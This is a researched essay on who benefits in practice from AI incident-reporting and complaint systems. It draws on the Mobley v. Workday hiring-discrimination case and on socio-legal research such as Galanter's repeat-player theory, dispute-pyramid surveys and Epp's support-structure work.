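# Who Benefits in Practice from AI Safety Reporting and Complaint Systems

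## The reporting and complaint channels, and what it means to benefit from one

AI safety reporting and complaint systems are procedures for companies to tell public authorities about dangerous events involving AI, and for people to ask an authority or a platform to act on a harm. Legislators in Europe and the United States have created several in the past few years, and online platforms have run similar ones for much longer. Lawmakers usually present these systems as helping the people harmed, but whether those people benefit most in practice is disputed. One case from the American job market illustrates why the question is hard to answer.

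Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty with a history of anxiety and depression and a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He says he has applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with software from Workday, a large supplier of human-resources systems, and got none of them. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts his allegation that he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

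Mobley filed a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination. According to *California Court Dismisses Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* (Karasik, 2024), he amended the charge in July 2021, and sixteen months later the EEOC dismissed it and notified him that he had the right to sue. He sued Workday in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint, let him rewrite it, and allowed part of the new version to go ahead. In May 2025 she let other applicants over forty join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so, according to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Workday denies that its tools discriminate and wants the group broken up. The hearing is on March 9, 2027. More than five years after the charge, no court has decided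 whether the software treated Mobley unfairly.

His complaint got him no job and no finding, but it did get him the notice that let him go to court, where he has changed the law a little. Saying more about whether he benefited requires being clear about which channel he used, who else had an interest in it, and what counts as a benefit.

### Four kinds of channel

Mobley's charge to the EEOC was a complaint. Complaints are one of four kinds of channel, which differ in who files, who receives the filing and what the filer can expect in return.

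| Channel | Who files | Who receives it | What the filer can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report: an account of a harmful or dangerous event | Usually the company involved, often under a legal duty | A public authority | Little, apart from having met the duty |
| Complaint: a claim that someone has broken a rule | An individual, a company or an organisation, depending on the law | A public authority | Consideration, and under some laws a decision |
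| Removal notice: a request to take down an item or stop listing it | The person depicted, a copyright owner, a government | A platform or search engine | Removal or refusal, sometimes by a deadline |
| Appeal: a request to review a platform's decision | The user whose item or account the platform restricted, or whose notice it turned down | The platform, and in some places an outside body | A second look |

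All four channels exist in current law. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to report critical safety incidents to the state. Under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act (2024), anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account but need not promise a result. The American Take It Down Act lets a person shown in an intimate image published without consent require a platform to remove it within 48 hours. Under the Digital Services Act, a European user who disagrees with a platform's moderation decision can ask the platform to review it and then go to a certified outside body, although the European Commission notes in *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* that these bodies cannot impose a binding settlement.

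A lawsuit fits none of the four channels, though a complaint may lead to one, as it did for Mobley. Not all accounts of AI incidents come from companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. In citizen reporting, journalists, watchdogs and members of the public record what they have seen. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a public monitor that lists the suit against Workday as an AI incident, in an entry titled *Workday Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Discrimination in Job Screening* (2026). Such an entry may be useful to researchers, but it doesn't oblige any authority to act.

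### Five kinds of actor

Workday is an incumbent, meaning a company already established in the market that the rules govern. It says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. Mobley is an affected individual, meaning someone harmed (in this case, allegedly) by an AI system, a data practice, a published item or a platform's decision. The EEOC is an example of a government body. Governments write the rules and receive the reports, but they also have their own aims and sometimes file requests themselves.

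Mobley's story leaves out two other kinds of actor, well-resourced claimants and representative bodies. Well-resourced claimants file on their own behalf and can pay for staff, lawyers or software to do it. Examples include a film studio looking for pirated copies and a rich man who wants an old news story removed from search results. Representative bodies, such as privacy and consumer groups, bring claims on behalf of individuals. The 15,000 people who joined Mobley's suit came together for a single case, so they are not a representative body in this sense. A standing organisation can use what it learns from one case in the next.

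A company can move between these roles within a day. It may be an incumbent when a regulator wants an incident report from it, and a well-resourced claimant when it sends a copyright notice.

### Five kinds of benefit

The most obvious benefit is a tangible gain, meaning something a party wins in the case at hand, such as damages, a job offer or the removal of a photograph. Mobley and the other plaintiffs want money and a court order that would make Workday change its practices, but so far they have neither.

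A rule gain is what a party wins by influencing the rule applied to later cases, and Mobley has one. American job-discrimination statutes apply to employers, and they define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Workday argued that the statutes don't cover software vendors. Judge Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if its customers have delegated a traditional employer function to it, such as rejecting applicants. She had asked Workday's lawyers to consider a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without the employers knowing what it does. Those employers didn't intend to discriminate, so if the law doesn't reach the vendor, nobody is liable for the discrimination. The argument is persuasive, but the ruling came at an early stage, when a judge must take the plaintiff's allegations as true, and other courts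 are free to disagree.

Someone who suspects that a machine rejected him usually cannot examine it, so a case can also help by forcing some facts into the open. Workday's latest filings show that, by its own count, 112 of the employers at issue had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not. But a federal judge ruled in 2026 that Workday need not hand over its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protects it, Law360 reported.

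Protection for having complied matters most to companies. The plainest form is legal protection, as in American copyright law, which spares a platform from damages over its users' copying if it promptly removes an item after a valid notice and meets other conditions. Companies can also get a softer form of protection by pointing to their own diligence. Workday told a reporter that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups (Marbella, 2026, *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*). It is unclear whether these are the tests the plaintiffs cannot see. If they are, the company gets some of the credit for testing while the plaintiffs cannot check the results.

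The last benefit is the advantage a firm gains when a reporting system burdens its competitors. A reporting or audit duty with a roughly fixed cost burdens a firm with thousands of customers less than a start-up with twenty, so an incumbent may come out ahead of its smaller rivals even though it pays too. A firm can also use a complaint channel directly against a competitor. The EU now lets downstream providers, companies that build AI systems on someone else's general-purpose model, complain about the model's maker, which may be both their supplier and their competitor. Motive is hard to prove in either situation, and a complaint that hurts a rival may be justified.

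One event can produce several of these gains for different parties. Judge Lin's order of July 2024 let Mobley continue his case and gave applicants who had never filed anything a ruling they might use later. The EEOC had dismissed his charge but then filed a brief supporting his theory, as the law firm Seyfarth recounts, so the order gave it a reading of the law it favoured without it having to bring the case. Workday lost on the main point but won a smaller one, because the judge found that on the facts alleged it was not an "employment agency", a term she reserved for businesses that find workers for employers. Other vendors can cite that finding. Smaller vendors also face the same new liability with fewer customers to spread the legal bills over, which might eventually help Workday, though that is a guess.

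### Why complaint counts and success rates mislead

The court labelled that order "granted in part and denied in part", so it is hard to count as either a win or a loss. Cases that never enter such a count are a bigger problem.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers the kind of tool that Mobley complains of. It bars employers from using automated hiring tools without a recent bias audit, and requires them to publish information about the audit and give candidates certain notices. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023, and its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* invites the public to report employers that break it. But in *Advocacy Testimony Impact of Automation Intro 1066*, its testimony on a later bill, the department said it had not received a significant number of complaints under the law.

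A low complaint count could mean that employers are behaving well, or that applicants have no way of knowing when they aren't. The notice tells candidates that software is judging them, so an employer that skips it also removes the most likely source of a complaint about it. The audits have gaps too. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, they measure disparate impact (whether a tool passes over some groups more than others, intended or not) only by race and gender, so a tool that marked down everyone over forty could pass.

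Part of Workday's defence relies on the same blind spot. To belong to the age-discrimination group, a person must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and the company argues that there is no evidence of this for the great majority of the 15,000. That may be right, but evidence would also be missing if each employer decides whether to switch the features on and applicants see only a rejection email. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that more than 356 million applications went through its recruiting software in 2024, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Many of those came from the same people, and the AI features never processed many others, so the figure doesn't measure harm, though nobody outside Workday has a better denominator.

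Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 1,000 people, ten of them complain and eight win. The success rate for complaints is 80 per cent, but 992 people get nothing. Officials could accurately report the success rate yet have no way to calculate how many people got nothing.

Settlements push the success rate the other way, making it too low. When both sides can predict how a case would end, they have good reason to settle and save the cost of a fight, which leaves the doubtful cases for a judge or regulator to decide. Suppose that 100 people file, 60 have strong claims and settle for decent sums, and 10 of the remaining 40 win. The published success rate is 25 per cent, although 70 of the 100 got something. One clear American example of a discriminatory hiring program ended in a settlement. iTutorGroup's software asked applicants for their date of birth and automatically rejected women aged 55 or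 older, according to the EEOC complaint described in Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), and the company settled with the agency in August 2023. A count of contested judgments would leave that case out, but may one day include Mobley's, in which the two sides disagree about whom the software scored.

A channel's success rate covers only the complaints that people filed and did not settle. To interpret it fairly, readers need a rough idea of how many people were harmed, which of them filed, what the settlements paid, and whether anything changed for those who didn't file. Few systems publish all of this, and without it, a success rate, whether high or low, is weak evidence of how well the channel works for individuals.

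### Why the evidence comes from older systems

The AI regimes are too new to have much of a record. National authorities in the EU received enforcement powers under the AI Act on August 2, 2026, but the duties for high-risk systems, including some used in employment, will not apply until December 2, 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls that postponement the most consequential change in a recent package of amendments. A European in Mobley's position could already complain to such an authority if her country has set one up, but the Act's main duties for hiring software would not yet bind its maker. She could still rely on older law, such as the rules on discrimination and privacy.

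Older systems have run long enough that we can see who uses them. American copyright owners have sent removal notices under the same statute since 1998, and Europeans have complained under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, since 2018. CSET also drew on older systems in its work on incident reports. It looked at healthcare, transport and cybersecurity, and found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

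Evidence from copyright and privacy complaints applies to some AI reporting channels better than others. Copyright notices and notices about intimate images go to the same platforms, often through similar forms, so the copyright record is a fair guide to how platforms handle requests in bulk. It is a poor guide to who will send notices about intimate images, because film studios expect to send thousands of notices, while a person in an image hopes to send only one. Privacy complaints are more like complaints about AI, since in both the person often cannot see what the company did. But a person with a privacy complaint can often name the company that holds her data, while a rejected applicant may not know that AI was involved.

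The inference is weakest for incident reporting. Unlike a plane crash, a model that ranks older applicants slightly lower leaves no date, place or wreckage for investigators to examine, so someone has to decide that the ranking is an incident before anyone can report it. In a mandatory system, the company usually makes that decision.

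## The view that frequent users of a legal system gain most

A company that has to decide every month whether something counts as an incident learns how the authority reacts, while a rejected applicant like Mobley meets the system once. Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, argued that this difference explains much about who benefits from the law. He acknowledged in the subtitle, "Speculations on the Limits of Legal Change," that he was guessing, and he relied on other people's scattered studies. He wanted to know when litigation can make a society more equal. Most scholars started with the rules and then looked at the people they affect, but Galanter started with the parties and asked how they differ.

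He wrote mainly about courts but expected the same analysis to apply to regulators and rule-makers. He illustrated this with a quote from a lobbyist for the women's movement: "The most threatening thing I can say is that we'll be back."

### Repeat players and one-shotters

Galanter assumed a legal system in which people and organisations of unequal wealth keep coming into conflict, and court-like bodies settle many of the conflicts by rules that are supposed to be the same for everyone. In this system, the rules are complicated, so people hire specialists when they can. Judges fill gaps in the rules as they go, so the result of one case affects later ones. Many parties settle because the courts have too few staff to hear every case in full. Higher bodies announce rules that lower bodies have to apply, but some of those rules never take effect in daily life, or "penetrate" it, in Galanter's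 terms.

Most of this is true of complaint systems too. The assumption about later cases is the least likely to hold, because a platform may reject one appeal without affecting any others. But Galanter required only that a party can predict how one outcome will affect the next, so a regulator's decision can meet that condition even if it formally binds nobody.

Galanter divided parties into two types. A repeat player has been through similar cases and expects more of them, has little at stake in any single one, and can pursue its long-run interests. Insurers, prosecutors and finance companies are typical. A one-shotter has a claim that is too large relative to his means, or too small relative to the cost of a remedy, to handle routinely. Losing a career to a faulty screening tool creates a large claim, while a user whose app kept her location data a month too long has a small one that would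 cost her more to pursue than she could win.

One-shotters and repeat players are ends of a scale, and a person can be in court often without being a repeat player in Galanter's sense. The police may arrest a destitute alcoholic every month, but he doesn't have the money to plan for the long run. A repeat player also doesn't have to go to court, and Galanter suspected that the most successful ones are those whose opponents give up.

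He listed nine advantages of repeat players, and each is easy to picture in a complaint system.

1. They know what is coming and can set up the transaction to suit themselves. A platform writes both its terms of service and its appeal form, so it decides which grounds for appeal a user can tick.
2. They build up expertise and spread their fixed costs. A film studio's ten-thousandth copyright notice costs it almost nothing, while an amateur photographer sending her first has to find out what a valid notice contains.
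3. They get to know the staff. Galanter cited a small claims court where the clerk came to trust the big creditors' version of events, because he knew them and the debtors were strangers. A company's privacy officer may be on similar terms with a regulator's case handlers.
4. They have a reputation that makes their threats believable. If a company has never paid a complainant before a formal decision, the next complainant has reason to think that it won't start with her.
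5. They can play the odds. A company with 500 complaints against it can take risks that lose some cases and pay off over the whole series, but a woman who runs her shop through a suspended account has to take the safest offer.
6. They can lobby for better rules. A developer that files incident reports every year has good reason to comment when officials consult on what an incident is, and its experience makes the comments persuasive.
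7. They can seek a rule gain in the case itself. A data broker might pay off the complainant with good evidence and fight the one with poor evidence.
8. They can tell which rules will matter in practice. A company might give way on a grandly worded right to an explanation and save its effort for the clause on who may inspect its records.
9. They can afford to make a favourable rule stick. A studio that wins a removal can pay someone to watch for new copies, whereas a person whose photograph reappears on another site has to find it herself.

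### Passive and overloaded institutions

These advantages would matter less if officials looked for wrongs themselves and had time to investigate each one properly. Galanter pointed out that courts instead wait for someone to bring a case, which favours people who know their rights and can afford to act on them. Courts then leave each side to collect its own evidence, as if both had the same money and skill.

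He gave the example of the landlord and tenant court in Detroit, where clerks handed landlords the forms and helped to fill them in. If a tenant had no lawyer, the judge usually didn't question the landlord's claims, but judges often asked tenants for rent receipts. When a landlord was late, the court kept his case open until the end of the roll call, about 45 minutes. It did nothing similar for late tenants until researchers asked why. This could happen without corruption because the court had spent years collecting rent and its staff knew the landlords.

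Too few staff makes matters worse. Delay reduces the value of a win, keeping a case alive costs money, and officials who want to clear their lists encourage people to settle. Delay also protects whoever already has the thing in dispute, which is usually the repeat player. In a complaint about personal data, for instance, the company has the data and can go on using it while the complaint waits. (The 48-hour limit in the Take It Down Act is an attempt to put the cost of delay on the platform instead.)

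Suppose an authority has ten case officers, each with 1,600 working hours a year, and receives 2,000 complaints, which leaves eight hours for each. A complaint that names the rule, attaches the records and sets out the legal argument might take eight hours to decide. A letter that says "the computer turned me down" might take forty, because the officer first has to find out which system was involved. An officer who treats everyone politely and wants to get through the list will still finish five well-prepared complaints in the time one such letter takes.

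### Playing for rules

The seventh advantage is the least obvious and probably the most important for the future of a new law. Suppose a company expects 1,000 similar claims, and a ruling against the company on the first would make it pay €2,000 on each, or €2 million in all. The first claimant has good evidence and a 70 per cent chance of winning her €2,000.

A ruling is worth €1,400 to her on average (0.7 × €2,000), before legal costs. The company offers €3,000, which is more than she could get by winning, so she accepts. Settling costs the company far less than the €1.4 million (0.7 × €2 million) it would lose on average if a judge decided the case.

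A second claimant has lost his paperwork and has only a 20 per cent chance of winning. Fighting him costs the company €400,000 on average, and if it wins, as it probably will, the ruling defeats the other claims. Paying the first claimant and fighting the second costs about €403,000 on average, against €1.4 million for fighting the first. If many companies reason like this, most published rulings come from weak claims, and companies win about four in five of them. Anyone who reads only the rulings will think that such claims are usually weak. The first claimant does better than she could have in court, but the other 998 lose out because their chance of a favourable rule falls from 70 per cent to 20 per cent.

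American car makers did much the same thing in the 1960s, according to a study by Stewart Macaulay that Galanter quoted. Dealers whose contracts the makers had cancelled were suing under a law on good faith. The makers could justify spending $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case they could have settled for $10,000, because they wanted guidelines for the future. They fought when the facts were bad for the dealer and settled when the facts were good. Most dealers wanted the money more than a precedent.

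*A Classic at 25* (Lempert, 1999), a commentary on the research that Galanter's essay inspired, describes Catherine Albiston's study of suits under the Family and Medical Leave Act, which gives American workers a right to leave. Employers can ask a judge to throw out a case before trial, and they can choose which of those rulings to appeal. Albiston argued that they could build up favourable case law this way even while losing most cases. Richard Lempert, a law professor at Michigan, liked the idea but noted that nobody knew whether employers did this deliberately or just filed the motions as a matter of routine.

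The strategy depends on most claimants either not coming forward or having weak cases. If all 1,000 had evidence as good as the first and each held out for €3,000, the company would pay €3 million, more than if it had lost. The strategy also depends on claimants not telling each other what they were paid. Galanter had heard that in car accident claims, where the lawyers know what others have received, a settlement works rather like a precedent.

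The first claimant could also have asked for more. On these numbers, the company would do better to pay her anything up to €1 million than to let a judge hear her case. Galanter noted in a footnote that one-shotters have no future dealings with the company to protect and can fight as hard as they like, so they may have the stronger bargaining position if they can do real damage and convince the other side that they will. Seeming a little irrational helps. But the claimant would have to know about the other claims and be able to pay for a long fight, and few people with a privacy complaint are in that position. Galanter proposed organising one-shotters into groups that could plan like repeat players.

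### What the court records show

In *Afterword*, published a year after the essay, Galanter collected what numbers he could find. The best came from Craig Wanner's sample of more than 7,000 civil cases in Baltimore, Cleveland and Milwaukee. Of every 100 cases, organisations brought 40 against individuals and won a complete victory in 65 per cent of those. Individuals brought 14 against organisations and won a complete victory in 20 per cent. Every 100 cases therefore produced 26 complete victories for organisations suing individuals and 2.8 for individuals suing organisations. Galanter admitted that he had no direct evidence that strategic advantages caused the gap. Many of the organisations may have had good claims.

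Later researchers studied appeals. Appeal judges mostly uphold the lower court's decision, so a party's raw win rate depends heavily on how often that party brings the appeal. To correct for this, researchers use a measure called net advantage, which is the percentage of its own appeals that a party wins minus the percentage of its opponents' appeals against it that succeed.

Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues (1987), in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?*, sampled 5,904 opinions from 16 state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970. Because opinions rarely mention the parties' wealth, the researchers sorted parties by type and assumed that some types were stronger than others, such as a city compared with a shopkeeper. Stronger parties won 42.0 per cent of their appeals against weaker ones, and weaker parties won 36.8 per cent of theirs, a net advantage of 5.2 points. The advantage was 9.3 points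 where the roles were clearest, in cases between landlords and tenants, creditors and debtors, and employers and workers. The researchers called the overall advantage "rather small".

*Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* (Farole 1999) found a much bigger advantage for the stronger party. In 1,981 opinions from five states, dating from 1975 to 1990, the stronger party had a net advantage of 20.6 points. Most of that came from governments. Businesses had an edge of only 3.2 points over individuals, which could easily be chance. After allowing for the subject of the case and whether Democrats or Republicans controlled the court, Farole estimated that an individual who appealed had a 40 per cent chance of winning, compared with 62 per cent for a state government.

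In *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* (1999), Songer, Sheehan and Haire studied a random sample of published decisions by the federal courts of appeals from 1925 to 1988. The "haves" stayed ahead throughout, under both the pro-business judges of the 1920s and the liberal judges of the 1960s, and the federal government did best of all. To check one of their assumptions, they also looked at a sample of 30 cases from 1988 and found that none of the individuals had appeared in those courts in the previous five years.

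The table gives the net advantages from Wheeler and colleagues, from Farole, and from three earlier studies that Songer and colleagues summarise.

| Court and period | Government | Businesses | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 US state supreme courts, 1870–1970 | +11.8 (city and state) | +3.1 | −1.5 |
| Five US state supreme courts, 1975–1990 | +32.3 (state) | −2.4 | −12.5 |
| Three federal appeal circuits, 1986 | +45.1 (federal) | +1.6 | −18.2 |
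| US Supreme Court, 1953–1988 | +35.9 (federal) | −11.9 | −17.4 |
| Philippine Supreme Court, 1961–1986 | −10.8 (all levels) | −9.1 | +13.7 |

The last two rows fit Galanter's view poorly. In the US Supreme Court, the federal government did well, but big businesses did slightly worse than individuals, and poor people had a net advantage over state governments. Results there depended on whether liberals or conservatives were in the majority. Roosevelt Forward's *The Supreme Court's Pro-Wealthy Bias Is Growing* (2026) covers 1,782 decisions that moved resources directly between rich and poor. Over time, the justices' votes for the wealthy side have split along party lines. In the Philippines, individuals beat both governments and businesses. Stacia Haynie, who studied the court there, suggested that judges in developing countries may side with the poor to win public support.

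But high courts hear few cases, in public, and by that stage even a weak party has usually found a competent lawyer. A complaint office is more like the Detroit landlord court, so the trial-court numbers are probably the better guide.

### Whether experience or money makes the difference

None of these researchers could observe experience directly, so they assumed that governments and companies have it and individuals don't. Governments and companies also have more money, which could also explain the results. Galanter warned that repeat players and the rich are different groups, though they overlap. Lempert thought Galanter had still given experience too much credit. Criminal defendants get worse results the more often they appear, because judges punish previous convictions. Governments may win appeals because judges defer to them, or because their overworked lawyers drop weak appeals.

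One way to separate the effect of experience from that of size is to follow a single company as it gains experience. Hamzehzadeh (2010), in *Repeat Player vs. One-Shotter*, did this with Wal-Mart, using a random sample of 226 employment cases from the 1960s to the 2000s. The company did better once it had become a repeat player, as Galanter would predict. But it had also become enormous, so the study can't show which change mattered.

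Studies of lawyers are more helpful, because a one-shotter can hire someone else's experience. *Which "Haves" Come Out Ahead and Why?* reports that American tax auditors' decisions varied with social status when taxpayers represented themselves, but not when a tax practitioner represented them. Yoav Dotan found that richer people suing public agencies in Israel's High Court did slightly better than poorer people, but not when the poorer ones had lawyers. But in *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, Szmer, Songer and colleagues interviewed more than 60 federal appeal judges, analysed case results, and found that repeat players hire better lawyers and that the lawyers themselves add to their success.

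People can therefore buy some of the advantage by hiring a lawyer. Those who can't pay miss out, but a free advice service could give them some of it. Galanter didn't think lawyers could remove the whole advantage, because a company can sacrifice one of its cases to protect the next hundred, while a lawyer with a hundred separate clients can't ethically sacrifice one of them for the rest.

Lempert's broader objection is that success in court has little to do with why the powerful do well. He pointed instead to inheritance, education, campaign money and lobbying, and guessed that a dollar spent on lobbyists buys more favourable law than a dollar spent on litigation. He expected poorer people to do better in court, relative to the rich, than they do elsewhere. Companies also handle many disputes in their own internal tribunals, which these figures don't include.

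Lempert was also unsure that the "haves" come out ahead even in court. Win rates leave out settlements, which may include large payments to claimants, and a win is not always worth much. Creditors win most small claims cases but often collect only part of the money. When Neil Vidmar counted a case as a business victory only if the business had won at least half of what it asked for, its advantage over individuals disappeared. Lempert guessed that the "haves" do fare better in court, mostly for reasons other than repeat play. That seems a fair reading of the evidence up to 1999, and the later studies of Wal-Mart and of appeal lawyers don't overturn it.

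### Predictions for AI complaints and reports

Galanter's theory is still useful for AI complaint and reporting systems, because it makes claims that their records could show to be wrong.

- **Frequent filers should succeed more often than first-time filers with equally good claims.** They should also send a large share of everything that a channel receives, but that alone would prove little, since a studio with many films to protect has many reasons to write. If first-timers do just as well once researchers compare like with like, the theory fails here.
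- **The gap should be widest where the complainant has to supply the proof and the office has a backlog.** It should be narrower where officials investigate for themselves or have to act by a fixed date. If the gap is the same in both settings, then Galanter was wrong about passive and overloaded institutions.
- **Complaints that companies settle should be stronger than the ones that officials decide.** An authority could test this by having someone grade a sample of both without knowing the outcome. If the settled complaints are no stronger, companies are probably not playing for rules, and published decisions are a better guide to the merits of complaints than the €3,000 example suggests.
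- **Experience should help even when money is equal.** A person of modest means who has complained several times, or who has a helper who has, should do better than an equally poor first-timer. If only money makes a difference, Lempert is right, and teaching people how to complain will do much less for them than paying for their lawyers.

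## The view that organised claimants can close the gap

Galanter's account also suggests a remedy. If weak parties lose because each of them deals with the law once, alone and short of money, then an organisation that brings cases regularly, with lawyers and a budget, might win what they can't. Scholars who hold this view agree that companies usually do better than individuals, but add that the gap depends on what support the individual has, which a country can change. Their argument starts before the complaint stage, because most people with something to complain about never file a complaint.

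### From injury to claim

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divided that earlier stretch into naming, blaming and claiming. Naming means realising that an experience was an injury. They imagined people living downwind of a nuclear test site, some of whom have cancer without knowing it and so can't seek compensation. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation used to take for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became grounds for compensation only when they began to see it as a problem.

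Blaming means holding someone else responsible and believing that something could be done. A worker does this when he decides that his employer, or the company that made the insulation, is at fault. Claiming means telling the company he blames and asking for a remedy. If the company refuses, offers less or delays so long that the worker takes it as a refusal, the two sides have a dispute.

Hiring software makes all three steps harder. Suppose a 58-year-old bookkeeper applies for 40 jobs and a screening tool wrongly marks her down for 15 of them. She is rejected for all 40, and the emails all look the same, so she doesn't name the injury. Even if she were notified that software had scored her, she wouldn't know that the score was unfair. She may decide that her CV is out of date, and Felstiner and colleagues noted from research in psychology that people who blame themselves are less likely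 to see an injury or complain about one. Or she may blame the employer, who may not know how the tool treats older people. If she does work out that the vendor is at fault, she has to claim against a company she has never dealt with, over a score she has never seen. Mobley probably got further than most because he had applied for so many jobs through the same supplier's software.

An organisation could do the naming for her by sending out a few hundred pairs of applications that differ only in the date of birth, which a single jobseeker would hardly have time to do. An authority with access to the employer's records could go further and list the people the tool marked down. Felstiner and colleagues similarly suggested that a researcher could find house buyers with unfair loan contracts by reading the contracts.

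They also imagined a population in which 30 per cent of people would develop cancer but only 10 per cent knew they had it, and proposed comparing the schooling of that 10 per cent with everyone else's. A good audit of a hiring tool could provide the equivalent of the 30 per cent, the share of people the tool injured. Officials could then estimate how many injured people never complained, and check whether those who did were better educated.

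Felstiner and colleagues were therefore suspicious of reforms that only make claiming easier. Small claims courts and fee waivers help people who have already named an injury and blamed someone for it. If those people tend to be better off, the reforms widen the gap. By the same logic, a simpler form for complaints about AI would mostly help people who already know that an AI system harmed them.

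### The dispute pyramid

Miller and Sarat (1980), in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, measured how many people drop out between blaming someone and going to court. In January 1980, interviewers telephoned about 1,000 households in each of five American court districts and asked about 33 kinds of problem over the previous three years, leaving out most problems worth less than $1,000. About 42 per cent of households reported at least one grievance. The table shows what happened to every 1,000 grievances, based on those that had ended by the interview.

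| Stage | All grievances | Accidents and other injuries | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grievances | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims | 718 | 857 | 294 |
| Disputes | 449 | 201 | 216 |
| Used a lawyer | 103 | 116 | 29 |
| Filed in court | 50 | 38 | 8 |

Mobley alleges discrimination. Seven in ten people who thought someone had discriminated against them never asked for a remedy. Of those who did ask, 58 per cent got nothing, so only about 123 of every 1,000 people with such a grievance got any part of what they wanted. For grievances of all kinds, about 488 of every 1,000 did.

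A review of the same five districts found many bodies that would take these people's discrimination problems at little cost. Miller and Sarat suggested that some would rather keep looking for work than fight for a job they no longer wanted, and that others feared being known as troublemakers.

Accident victims did much better. About three-quarters of their claims met no resistance, which Miller and Sarat attribute to the routine way insurers handle them. When there was a dispute, 58 per cent of accident victims used a lawyer, compared with 13 per cent of people with a discrimination dispute. American accident lawyers often work for a share of the winnings, so their clients need no money up front. But accidents are also easier to notice and prove, and the survey can't separate that from the effect of lawyers and insurers.

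Familiarity with the law also seems to help people name their grievances. Households that had used a lawyer were about 11 percentage points more likely to report a grievance than similar households that had not, though some had presumably hired the lawyer because of that grievance.

*Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* pointed out that the pyramid has no layer for injuries that nobody noticed, since a survey can't record them. For AI, that missing layer may well be the largest. Miller and Sarat also didn't know how many of the grievances were justified.

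Americans may not be unusual in any of this. Herbert Kritzer, who studies how people use the law, found that people with similar problems made claims, hired lawyers and went to court at much the same rates in different countries, according to *Kritzer on Complaining & Claiming*, a post on the dispute-resolution blog Indisputably. The kind of problem seems to matter more than any national tendency to sue.

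### Organisations, lawyers and money

In October 1958, Chicago police officers forced their way into the home of James and Flossie Monroe without a warrant, hit them and their children, and questioned Mr Monroe for ten hours about a murder he had nothing to do with. The family sued and lost twice. In 1961, the Supreme Court ruled that they could sue the officers in federal court.

*The Rights Revolution* (Epp, 1998) looks at who else took part in the Monroes' case, which sounds like a story of determined one-shotters and sympathetic judges. The Illinois branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a rights organisation, had studied a sample of Chicago court cases and found that the police held more than half of the people they arrested for over 17 hours without charge. One of the ACLU's leading lawyers was the main author of the Monroes' brief, and the justice who wrote the ruling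 had already cited the study in a speech. The ruling exposed officers to lawsuits but not the cities that employed them. The legal fund of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, campaigned to make cities liable too, and the Court did so in 1978, 17 years later.

Epp calls the organisations, lawyers and money behind such cases a support structure. He uses the idea to explain why individual rights, excluding property rights, grew from less than 10 per cent of the Supreme Court's decisions in the mid-1930s to almost 70 per cent by the late 1960s. Before that increase, rights organisations grew, the legal profession became more diverse and new sources of money appeared. The usual explanations are the Bill of Rights, liberal judges or a public that believed in rights. But the Bill of Rights was 125 years old before the Court paid it much attention, and rights cases began to increase long before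 liberals had a majority.

Epp then compared the United States with three other countries that have English-style legal systems. He covered the years 1960 to 1990 and looked especially at women's rights and the rights of criminal defendants.

| Country | Bill of rights | When judges were most sympathetic | Support structure | Growth in court protection of rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Since 1791 | 1953–1969 | Large and varied | Strong |
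| Canada | Since 1982 | After the early 1980s | Growing | Strong |
| Britain | None | 1960s and early 1970s, modestly | Growing, but narrower | Some |
| India | Since 1950 | Late 1970s and early 1980s | Weak | Weakest |

The most telling case is India, where judges had a bill of rights and tried to start a rights revolution themselves. Few cases followed up their efforts, because Indian lawyers mostly worked alone and almost no foundations paid for public-interest cases. In Britain, rights expanded somewhat without a bill of rights, partly because groups such as the Child Poverty Action Group brought cases that removed some of the sex discrimination in social security law.

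Four countries are a small sample, and cause and effect run in both directions. Epp accepts that favourable rulings encouraged organisations to spend more on litigation, and that rulings on the right to a lawyer created some of the resources for later cases. Still, the judges and the constitution can't explain why so little happened in India.

The company with 1,000 claims against it shows why the money has to come from somewhere other than the claimant. The first claimant's case is worth only €1,400 to her on average. If it costs €20,000 to bring, she would be foolish to bring it, and no lawyer would take it for a share of the winnings. But a ruling that settled all 1,000 claims would be worth €1.4 million on average to the claimants as a group. Epp makes the same point about rights in general, which benefit far more people than the person who sues. An organisation acting for all 1,000 would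 have good reason to spend the €20,000 and to turn down the €3,000 that the company offers the first claimant.

Galanter preferred organising claimants to changing the rules. Epp (1999), in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*, notes that Galanter also proposed more money for legal services and better access to legal knowledge. Epp reads him as saying that gains from a new rule or a sympathetic judge rarely last, while gains from organisation might. A company that loses under a new rule can look for a way round it, and an individual whose own case is over won't be there to bring the next one.

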